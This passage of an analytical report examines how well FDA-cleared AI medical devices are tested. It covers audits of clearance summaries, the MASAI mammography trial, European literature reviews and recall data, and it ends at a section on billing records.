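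*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a paper on the language of AI, made the opposite mistake. It reports that Windecker and colleagues found no clinical performance study for 24% of devices and unpublished studies for a further 44%. But the 44% includes the 24%, and for the remaining 20% of devices it is unknown whether a study was done. Windecker and colleagues did not find any unpublished studies.

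Lin and colleagues defend the use of summaries by arguing that most efficacy and safety data should appear in them. The federal rule on clinical tests partly supports this argument. If an application rested on a large trial, the company would have a duty and a commercial reason to mention it, so the audits are probably right that randomized trials are rare. The audits are less reliable about small retrospective tests, which a company could easily reduce to a sentence or describe as something else. A study missing from a summary may also exist elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers for 272 of their 691 devices.

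### Percentages with changing denominators

The abstract of Lin's audit states that "only 6 devices (1.6%)" reported data from randomized trials. Six is 1.6% of the 368 devices with a stated study design, but 0.9% of all 691 devices. The same sentence gives 7.7% for prospective studies, which is a share of all 691, so comparing the two percentages overstates how much of the prospective evidence comes from randomized trials. The paper's key points also state that 385 devices (53.3%) lacked a sample size. The percentage is right, but the number should be 368, as in the results.

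*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger problem of this kind. It assessed summaries from 2021 to 2025 against six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. For instance, a summary needed something like separate results for different groups of patients to meet the fairness principle. Testing at several institutions counted toward universality, and stress tests or checks with missing data counted toward robustness.

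The team retrieved 1,105 summaries and searched them automatically for words such as "bias", "usability" and "repeatability". Reviewers then judged whether each match was meaningful evidence or a passing mention, and also checked summaries that contained none of the words. They excluded 586 summaries at this stage for having no evidence related to the criteria. Of the 519 that remained, 128 had no evidence on any principle, which the abstract reports as 24.7%.

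That percentage is too low because it leaves out 586 of the 1,105 summaries, all of them without evidence. Adding these to the 128 already counted gives 714 summaries without evidence, or about 65% of the total. The shares for the individual principles fall by more than half when calculated over all 1,105 summaries.

| Evidence in the summary | Share of the 519 kept | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
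| None of the six principles | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Robustness | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The recalculation assumes the exclusions were correct. If the team wrongly excluded some summaries that did contain evidence, 65% is too high, but only a very large number of such mistakes would bring the figure back near 25%.

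Neither percentage is a failure rate for devices. Salih and colleagues write that missing evidence may reflect poor reporting rather than a failure to follow the principle. Meeting the six principles is also different from being accurate. A stroke program could have an excellent sensitivity figure in its summary and meet none of them, for example if the company tested it at one hospital and gave no results by age or sex.

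### Reports of harm after authorization

Lin and colleagues also searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about problems with medical devices, in November 2024. They found 489 reports for 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%). The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

A report does not prove that the device caused the event. Even if the device did, its AI may not be the cause, because the 691 devices include whole scanners and laboratory instruments, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The figures also cannot give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on.

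The low total is not good evidence of safety either. Lin and colleagues note that underreporting to MAUDE is well documented and that the database may miss diagnostic errors. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the patient may learn of it only months later, and nobody may connect the delay with the software. Among newer devices, 2.0% had at least one report, compared with 7.1% of older ones. Newer devices might be safer, but they have also had less time on the market to accumulate reports.

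### Whether disclosure has improved

Companies now report more about the people in their tests. The news organization STAT counted 161 AI products that the FDA authorized between 2012 and 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*. Thirteen of them (8%) had a public breakdown by gender and seven (4%) had one by race. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie and colleagues found data on sex for 43.5% of 168 devices from 2024, and on race or ethnicity for 15.5%. The two teams may have applied different standards, but the fivefold rise in the share of devices with data on sex is too large for that alone to explain.

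Reporting of performance figures has increased less. The summaries gave a sensitivity figure for 24% of the devices in Lin's study, which run to mid-2023, and for 32% of the 2024 devices in Almarie and colleagues' sample. Only 29% of those 2024 devices had both sensitivity and specificity. Some of the others are scanners or measuring tools, for which these are not natural measures, so even ideal reporting would not reach 100%.

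Lin and colleagues compared 437 devices that they describe as cleared before 2021 with 254 cleared later. The dividing line was probably closer to the end of 2021, because the current FDA list has only 346 decisions up to the end of 2020. The share of devices with bias assessments rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share with reported efficacy rose from 23.8% to 35.8%. But the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. The balance between prospective and retrospective studies did not change significantly.

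In the same comparison, reporting of "clinical outcomes" rose from 1.1% to 11.0%, but this increase deserves little weight. The percentages correspond to 33 devices, while elsewhere the audit reports only three with patient outcomes and five with efficiency measures, so the comparison probably used a broader category.

Salih and colleagues found no overall improvement from 2021 to 2025. The odds that a summary had evidence on at least three of the six principles rose by an estimated 2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. The share of summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. These trends cover only the 519 summaries left after the exclusions. If the excluded share changed from year to year, the trend across all summaries could differ.

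Future summaries may disclose more. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, a short standard description of an AI model. The recommendations are not binding, but if many companies follow the sample, future audits will find more evidence in the summaries. Some of the increase will come from tests that companies were already running but not describing.

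## What trials and journal papers show about cleared devices

Some testing of AI devices takes place after clearance or without the manufacturer, so it never appears in an FDA summary. Researchers can look for it in trial registries and medical journals. Two teams that searched for large numbers of devices got very different results. Lunde and five co-authors (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) linked peer-reviewed papers to only 12 of 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list, or 0.9%. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found such papers for 66% of 173 radiology products on sale in Europe.

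Most of the gap between 0.9% and 66% comes from how the teams searched. Differences between the two markets explain only part of it, since one audit of FDA summaries found papers for 39% of its 691 devices.

### The three phases of the PLOS study

In the first phase, a program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name and maker along with words for patient outcomes, such as "mortality", "readmission" and "complications". In the second, a program collected any links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of trials, from the FDA's web pages on 510(k) devices. In the third, the team searched PubMed for papers tagged with the registration numbers from those links.

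This process matched 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered study. Of the 34, 12 had results posted on the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Three had been evaluated for patient outcomes. The main text gives no separate count for the first phase, so these figures appear to come almost entirely from the links in the FDA's pages.

Lunde's team classified each study by its primary endpoint, the result it was mainly designed to measure. Death, stroke, heart attack, hospital admission, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities all counted as patient-centered. Three studies had a patient-centered primary endpoint, three measured workflow, and the other 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for patient benefit. A trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary result would not have qualified as patient-centered. The team didn't name the devices in the three patient-centered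 studies, but published trial identifiers in the article's supplementary data.

Of the 34 studies, 25 had 500 participants or fewer, including nine with fewer than 100. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. The abstract describes all 34 as prospective, but the article's table lists four as retrospective.

The team found registered studies for 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, or 0.3%, and for 31 of the 298 devices in all other specialties, or about 10%. This gap of more than thirtyfold is large enough to suggest that the search missed radiology trials. Some difference is expected, because a company can test radiology software on scans that hospitals already hold, which takes no recruitment and usually no registration, while the maker of a new heart monitor has to record new patients.

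Percentages within radiology mean little because there are so few trials. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author, said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which amounts to one trial out of three.

### MASAI, a trial that the search missed

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is a good check on the method because it was very large and tested a product the FDA had cleared. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as the first randomized trial to bring AI software into a mammography screening program. The trial used Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores each exam from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer.

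Two radiologists read each exam in the trial's control group, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read exams that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists also used the software's output as decision support.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are tumors that the readers overlooked, and others grew quickly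 after the exam.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out a ratio above 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so it passed narrowly. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, even though the best estimate is a 12% fall.

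A non-inferior result is valuable here because radiologists had much less work to do in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%. It also reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not rise noticeably with the extra detections.

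The improvement in detection took time to become clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's three planned analyses separately. It gives detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as misses, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is significant but needs careful interpretation, because the published rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 75 would otherwise have been found within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by far more than 11. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have surfaced later, or perhaps never.

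Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, which exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. The expert panel considers it an unlikely explanation for the additional tumors, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the smallest stage (38 against 48), though they present these comparisons as descriptive. The panel is probably right, but results from the next screening round would be a better test, and data on deaths from breast cancer would be better still.

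### Transpara's FDA clearances

The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0 on 2 June 2021 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2021), about seven weeks after the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7, enrolled its first participants. The product was therefore FDA-cleared for most of the enrollment period, but the clearance can't have depended on the trial's results.

The clearance does not cover everything that MASAI tested. The FDA's public summary for a later version, 2.1.0, describes Transpara as an aid for physicians while they interpret an exam. It does not mention using the score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read the exam. American screening exams usually have a single reader already, so a US clinic could not expect to save 44% of its reading work by copying the Swedish method.

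A public summary can reveal little about a well-studied product. ScreenPoint prepared that summary in June 2024, after the first MASAI results had appeared in 2023, but did not mention the trial. The company instead reported a test on 10,207 stored exams from seven EU countries and the United States, including 1,350 with confirmed cancer. The software reached an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary digital mammograms. The company listed these results under non-clinical performance data.

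Lunde's team almost certainly did not count MASAI either. The article lists no trial conducted solely in one country outside the United States, and MASAI took place only in Sweden. One listed trial has an unknown location, however, so it could be MASAI. The article cites an early MASAI paper only in its introduction, as an example of AI that already guides radiologists.

Each of the three phases could easily miss the MASAI trial. Its main result came out after the study's cut-off of 5 December 2025, but the abstract shows the difficulty with the first phase, because it mentions neither Transpara nor ScreenPoint and contains none of the outcome words that the program looked for. The second phase depended on links in the FDA's pages, and neither the 2021 entry nor the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) entry for version 2.1.0 has one. The third phase could only follow up registration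 numbers from the second, so it could miss MASAI even though the trial has been on ClinicalTrials.gov all along, under the number NCT04838756.

Adding MASAI would raise the number of radiology devices with a trial from three to four. The headline count of patient-outcome trials would probably stay at three, because an interval cancer rate is closer to a measure of screening accuracy than of survival or quality of life. The study's count of patient-outcome trials may therefore be more robust than its count of registered trials. We can't tell from one missed trial how many others there are, but MASAI has no unusual feature that would explain why only it was missed.

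### Other limits of the headline figure

The article acknowledges several of these problems. The researchers did not systematically search for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA page, and may have missed tests that companies never published. Elsewhere the article makes stronger claims, including that 97.5% of cleared devices "enter clinical use without a single registered prospective trial". The search shows only that, for 97.5% of the entries, the researchers could not reach a trial through the FDA's pages.

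AuntMinnie changed the claim in another way, reporting that most devices were not tested on patient outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance". The study would also have counted trials done after clearance, up to its cut-off date.

Counting entries rather than products also lowers the percentages. Transpara has at least four clearances, because the FDA (2022) cleared version 1.7.2 separately and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry covers a modified version 2.1.0. If a trial tests one version, the others can look untested. At about 1.35 entries per product, the 1,357 entries correspond to roughly 1,000 products, so the share with a registered study could be nearer 3.4%, which is still low.

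Evidence for one version of a product may not apply to the next. The study of different Transpara versions found that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The comparison was retrospective, but it suggests that MASAI's findings apply reasonably well to version 2.1. For products that change more between versions, a trial result may be out of date by the time it is published, as Lunde's team points out.

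The evidence looks thin partly because many of the devices are new. More than half of the 1,357 entries date from 2023 or later, and the MASAI trial took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. A company that began a similar trial on the day of clearance would often still be waiting for its main result. This does not explain the lack of evidence for older devices.

The article also doesn't compare AI devices with devices that lack AI, and it acknowledges that it can't show whether AI devices have weaker evidence than others. Its contrast with drugs, which need large trials before approval, is correct but reflects the law for all devices, with or without AI.

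The proposed remedy, trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance with results for separate subgroups, shows why companies run so few outcome trials. At the rates seen in MASAI, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers in total, far too few to compare two methods of reading. For common events such as readmission after heart failure, 2,000 patients may be plenty. For rare ones, an informative trial has to be run on a national scale, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for it when it can already sell the product.

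### Searching the literature product by product

Antonissen and colleagues looked for papers about 173 radiology AI products from a public register, all with the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They searched PubMed for each vendor or product name and checked the register and vendors' websites for further papers. Their search covered January 2015 to March 2023.

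Of the 421 papers that the team added to an earlier collection, 147 came from manual searches of the register and the websites, not from PubMed. For ScreenPoint, the supplement by Antonissen and colleagues lists one new paper from PubMed and ten from manual searching. Product names often appear only in the body of a paper, which PubMed does not search. An automated search like the first phase of the PLOS study would miss many such papers even if it did not also require outcome words.

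Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues had earlier applied nearly the same method to 100 products in 2020, and in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021) they reported peer-reviewed papers for 36. The share rose to 66% by 2023, partly because products had been around longer. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with papers rose from 39% to 81%. Judging by the published percentages, only about half of the 88 newer products had any. Papers tend to appear after a product goes on sale, so a list of newer products may look worse than it will later.

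Both teams sorted the papers with a scale that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991 for judging medical imaging. Its levels run from whether the technology works at all to whether society gains from it. The first column below covers the 237 papers from the 2020 review, and the second covers the 421 papers added by 2023. A paper can count at several levels.

| Level | What the study measures | 2020 review | Added by 2023 |
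|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works reliably or could be useful, e.g. whether it gives the same answer twice | 54 (22.8%) | 128 (30.4%) |
| 2 | Accuracy of the software by itself | 153 (64.6%) | 241 (57.2%) |
| 3 | Whether doctors diagnose better with it | 37 (15.6%) | 67 (15.9%) |
| 4 | Whether treatment or follow-up changes | 14 (5.9%) | 28 (6.7%) |
| 5 | Quality of life, illness or survival | 9 (3.8%) | 10 (2.4%) |
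| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | 4 (1.7%) | 9 (2.1%) |

In the terms used for the FDA count, levels 1 and 2 measure capability, and level 3 measures the capability of a doctor and the software together. Level 5 is the first to measure benefit to patients substantially, and very few papers reach it. The number of papers grew quickly between the two reviews, but the share at level 3 or above barely changed, from 22% in the first group to 24% in the second.

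The evidence looks somewhat better when counted by product. By 2023, 31% of the 173 products had at least one paper at level 3 or higher, up from 18% of the original 100. Another 35% had papers only at levels 1 and 2, and 34% had no papers. Chest imaging had the most products with higher-level evidence. Brain imaging had the most products overall, but most of these had only lower-level papers or none.

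Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that not every product needs evidence at the higher levels of the scale. If software takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough, and an expensive trial would mainly raise the price. This argument is reasonable for tools that measure the volume of a brain region, for example, but much less convincing for software that changes who gets a biopsy, because a more accurate reading can still lead to unnecessary treatment.

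A product also needed only one paper to count toward the 66%, even if that paper was a retrospective accuracy study written by the vendor's own employees. Among the newer papers, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective, both slightly lower than before. Of all the products, 39% had between one and three papers, so the evidence for many of these could come from a single hospital.

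A similar search in ophthalmology had a similar result. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 commercially available products in Europe, Australia and America that analyze images of the eye. The reviewers found at least one clinical evaluation for 29 of them (81%), but eight had only one. Most of the studies involved manufacturers' staff or money, and only 27% stated which version of the model they had tested.

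The European figures also show that product counts can be a poor measure of technical progress. According to Antonissen and colleagues, the number of new radiology AI products in Europe peaked at 44 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Meanwhile, yearly FDA authorizations of AI devices rose from 114 to 162. A difference in technical progress is unlikely to explain these opposite trends, since 51 of the 100 products in the 2020 review also had FDA clearance. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the European fall to weaker investor interest and to the EU's new Medical Device Regulation, which made certification slower and more expensive. Some recent products may also have been missing from the register in March 2023.

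### How many devices are well tested

The two reviews support a wide range, and its ends depend on what "well tested" means.

| Evidence required | Lunde, FDA list | Antonissen and colleagues, European radiology products |
|---|---|---|
| Any peer-reviewed paper | 0.9%, counting only papers tied to a registered study | 66% |
| A registered study | 2.5% | Not measured |
| A paper on diagnosis with AI, treatment, patients or costs (levels 3–6) | Not measured | 31% |
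| A study of patient outcomes | 0.2% | At most about 11% |

The 11% in the last row is an upper limit. The two reviews found 19 papers at level 5 in total, which would cover 11% of 173 products if each paper concerned a different product. Popular products have several papers each, so the true share is probably well below 11%.

The European percentages can't be applied directly to the FDA's list, because about a quarter of its entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, and both European reviews left out software that reconstructs images inside the scanner. The audit of 691 summaries found papers for 39% of FDA devices, and just under half of the European products with papers had evidence at level 3 or above. If that European proportion also held in the United States, about 18% of the FDA's devices would have evidence that goes beyond the accuracy of the software by itself. This rough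 estimate describes the situation around 2023 and could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

A reasonable estimate is that 3% to 30% of cleared devices have published evidence of an effect on diagnosis or care, with the upper half of that range more likely. For an effect on patient outcomes, the estimate is 0.2% to perhaps 5%. Trials such as MASAI may have raised both figures since 2023, but Antonissen and colleagues note that prospective evidence of this quality is still concentrated in breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy as the other area with strong randomized evidence of benefit, but polyp detectors make up only about 1% of the FDA's list.

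## What recalls add, and why few recalls prove little

Published trials cover so few AI devices that researchers have also looked at what happens to the devices after they go on sale. Recalls are a convenient source because the FDA publishes them and anyone can match them to its list of AI devices. By late 2024, roughly 5% to 6% of the listed devices had been recalled at least once. The rate could be low because the devices work well or because few people use them, and recall data alone can't show which.

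### How a recall enters the FDA database

FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as a correction or removal that a company carries out because a device violates FDA law. A correction fixes the device where it is, such as by repairing it, relabeling it or changing its settings, so a recall does not have to take a device off the market. A hospital may keep using a recalled program while the company patches it.

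Companies start almost all recalls themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that the manufacturer had identified the problem in 96% of cases and the FDA in nearly all the rest. The FDA ordered none of these recalls, and it has ordered only four device recalls since 1990, most recently in 1992.

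A recall usually begins when a company learns of a fault and decides to act. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* requires the company to report the action within 10 working days of starting it if it is meant to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. FDA staff then assess the danger and assign a class. Class I means a reasonable chance of serious harm or death. Class II means a temporary or reversible health problem, or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III means that harm is unlikely. This scale is the reverse of the one for devices, where class III is the riskiest. In the GAO's data, 9% of recalls were class I, 88% class II and 3% class III.

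The public database contains recalls the FDA has classified since November 2002. Since January 2017, it may also include company actions that the agency has not yet reviewed, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Recalls*. The FDA updates the entry when it classifies the recall and again when it closes the recall.

Recall totals are also administrative counts, and they depend on what companies must report. A company doesn't have to report a change that improves a device's performance without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation. Suppose a vendor learns that its program misses some small tumors and sends hospitals a retrained version. If the vendor reports the change as a fix for a health risk, a recall may follow. If it treats the change as an ordinary improvement, rightly or wrongly, the recall database will have no record of it.

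### Recalls among 950 AI devices

Lee and colleagues searched the recall database in November 2024 for the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in software shared by several scanners could produce several events.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance. Of all the devices, only an estimated 3.4% had a recall by the end of the first year, 6.5% by the end of the third and 8.2% by the end of the fifth. These estimates account for some devices having been on sale longer than others.

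Lee and colleagues describe the 43% as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference is probably due to the devices' age. About half of the 950 had been on the market for less than three years, and a young device can only have had early recalls. But recalls seem to cluster early even after allowing for this, since the risk of a first recall fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two.

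The study also found that 108 of the recalls (59.3%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall may stay open after the fault is fixed. GAO found that 62% of all device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were still ongoing, and FDA officials said they put off closing recalls because they lacked staff.

Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to have a recall, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are rare, this means nearly 2.8 times the risk. The estimate adjusts for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before or after the start of 2020, but not for how many people used the device or whether it included hardware.

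The link with publicly traded manufacturers was stronger, with an odds ratio of 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be responsible, and call for further study. A simpler explanation is that listed companies, which include the big scanner manufacturers, sell more units to more hospitals, so their faults have more chances to appear. They may also have larger departments to handle complaints and file recalls.

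### Clinical studies and hardware

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found recalls for 43 of them (4.8%) by the end of August 2024. They used the dataset that Windecker and colleagues had built from the FDA's summaries. This study and Lee's cover mostly the same devices, so they are not independent tests. Lee's study found 17 more devices with recalls. Its 47 extra devices and three extra months don't easily explain that difference, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

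| Group in Ren's study | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Summary states that there was no clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one. If we combine the "no study" and "doesn't say" groups, as Lee and colleagues did, the odds ratio is about 3.1, close to their 2.8.

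The difference is much smaller and less certain in Ren's adjusted model. The model estimates a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which devices not yet recalled are recalled in one group, divided by the same rate in another group. Devices whose summaries didn't say whether there was a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, which means that, under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

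The interval is compatible with no link between missing study information and recalls, and also with a large one. At the low end, missing information would go with a 16% lower hazard of recall, and at the high end, with a hazard three and a half times as great. Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, has a clinical study and has no reported safety problems. Based on the interval, the risk for a similar device with missing study information could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

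Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information was associated with a higher hazard. They required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, so a finding could qualify with a one-in-five chance that the true association was in the opposite direction. The 1.39 also doesn't apply to the 218 devices that had no clinical study. For a typical one of these devices, the model estimates a one-year risk of 4.9%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 16.8%.

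Hardware is one reason the raw comparison may mislead. A device with hardware can have a loose cable, a faulty battery or a manufacturing defect, none of which can affect a program sold by itself. In the adjusted model, combining software with hardware was associated with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66), the largest in the study. Manufacturers of scanners and other equipment may also run fewer clinical studies, perhaps because they can test image quality on artificial objects. If so, devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference, an effect statisticians call confounding.

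At recall rates of 12.1% with hardware and 2.1% without, hardware could explain the whole gap only if about 57% of the devices with no study included it, compared with 5% of those with a study. That split is possible but extreme, so hardware probably explains part of the gap and other differences explain some of the rest.

The adjusted figure could also be too low. Ren's model adjusts for safety problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing causes faults that lead to reports and then to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. The model also pulls weak associations toward zero, a reasonable precaution with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices. A modest link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but the two studies don't establish its size or show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

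Among medical devices in general, those that undergo stricter testing are recalled more often. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared 310 devices with premarket approval to 28,246 with 510(k) clearance and found that the approved devices had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. The approved devices are the riskiest to begin with, and the FDA watches them more closely after approval, so their higher hazard of recall doesn't mean that trials make devices dangerous.

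### Recalls that have little to do with AI

A recall of an AI device often concerns a part of the product other than the AI. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by root cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. They used the root causes in the FDA's data, which mostly follow the manufacturer's own analysis. Software caused 75 of the recalls (46%), compared with 9% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. In another 37 cases (23%), the manufacturer was still investigating. The remaining causes included device design and manufacturing processes.

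Even the 46% overstates the role of AI, because "software design" can cover a crash or a wrongly labeled image as well as a bad prediction. Lee and colleagues used different categories and attributed 109 of their 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors. These are closer to what people fear from medical AI, but a badly calibrated sensor in a laboratory instrument also causes measurement errors. Neither set of categories isolates failures of the AI model, so a falling recall rate would not show that the models had improved.

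### Why recalls per device mislead

AI devices appear to be recalled less often than other devices, but most have been on the market for much less time. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (2026) that 11.1% of all 48,376 devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled, compared with 6.3% of the AI devices in Lee's study. Half of the 510(k) devices had been on the market for at least 9.6 years. Dubin and colleagues estimated that 510(k) devices had a 12.6% chance of recall within nine years, which is not obviously worse than the 8.2% within five years for AI devices.

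Adjusting for time on the market still does not account for how much people use each device. In an invented example, three companies sell programs that check scans, users notice every failure, and each company recalls its program after five failures.

| Invented program | Scans per year | Failures per 100,000 scans | Failures per year | Time until recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 1 | 20 | 3 months |
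| B | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 5 years |
| C | 0 | Unknown | 0 | Never |

After two years, only program A has had a recall, although program B fails 100 times as often per scan. Program C has had no recalls because nobody uses it, so its failure rate is unknown. Comparing recalls per device would rank A as the worst of the three, even though it is far more reliable than B.

The same problem affects the figure for the whole FDA list. If hospitals used only half of the 950 devices in Lee's study (again an invented share), and all 60 devices with recalls were in that half, the recall rate among devices in use would be nearly 13%. A device without a recall may never have had a customer. A recall at least shows that some of the product had left the manufacturer's control, because the FDA does not count correcting unsold stock as a recall.

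Missing data on use could bias the link between clinical validation and recalls in either direction. If hospitals prefer products with published studies, those products are used more and have more chances to fail, so the raw comparison understates the value of testing. If the most heavily used products are scanners from large companies that ran no clinical study, the comparison overstates that value. Dubin and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that heavier use makes problems more likely to surface and that earlier studies had not adjusted for use. Dhawan and colleagues repeated the point in 2026.

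Recall records include one measure of scale, the number of units a company tells the FDA it made or distributed. One recall in Dhawan's study covered two lasers whose labels lacked a required "DANGER" symbol, and another covered about four million breast tissue expanders after reports of a rare cancer, yet each counts as one recalled device. The recall database has no unit numbers for devices without a recall, so researchers can't use it to calculate recalls per unit sold. Units are also a poor measure of software use, because one installation might process ten scans a day or a thousand.

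Some unsafe devices are never recalled. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a permanent birth control implant that Bayer withdrew from sale without a formal recall after major safety concerns. Faulty AI software could also go without a recall, because the diagnoses it misses may not be reported.

### What a true failure rate would require

The calculation itself is simple:

failure rate = failures ÷ uses

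Uses and failures are both hard to count. Counting uses requires a log of how many scans or patients each version of a program processed at each hospital. Counting failures requires a definition of failure and a search that doesn't depend on complaints. For a program that flags brain aneurysms, researchers could take a random sample of the scans it processed, including those it did not flag, and have specialists determine whether each one shows an aneurysm. They could then count the missed aneurysms and false alarms.

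Finding no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when more uses have been checked. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen uses contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. No failures in 300 scans would mean a rate below about 1%, and none in 30,000 would mean a rate below about 0.01%. The absence of recalls gives no such limit, because *n* is unknown and nobody has checked the individual results.

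Reports of injuries and malfunctions can't make up for the limits of recall data. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these reports to calculate rates or compare devices.

Better data may come from medical records. The FDA already allows some manufacturers to draw their reports from patient registries, electronic health records or insurance claims. These sources can also include patients for whom nothing went wrong. Dubin and colleagues expected that health records would eventually include the unique device identifiers that the FDA tracks, which would let researchers count the patients exposed to each product. To find out whether AI made care safer, researchers would also need the error rate of doctors working without it on similar patients.

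## How much cleared devices are used

No American agency logs how often doctors use each AI device, so researchers estimate use from insurance claims and surveys. AI use looks rare in claims, which record individual procedures, but common in surveys, where hospitals and doctors report whether they use AI at all.

### How a use becomes a billing record

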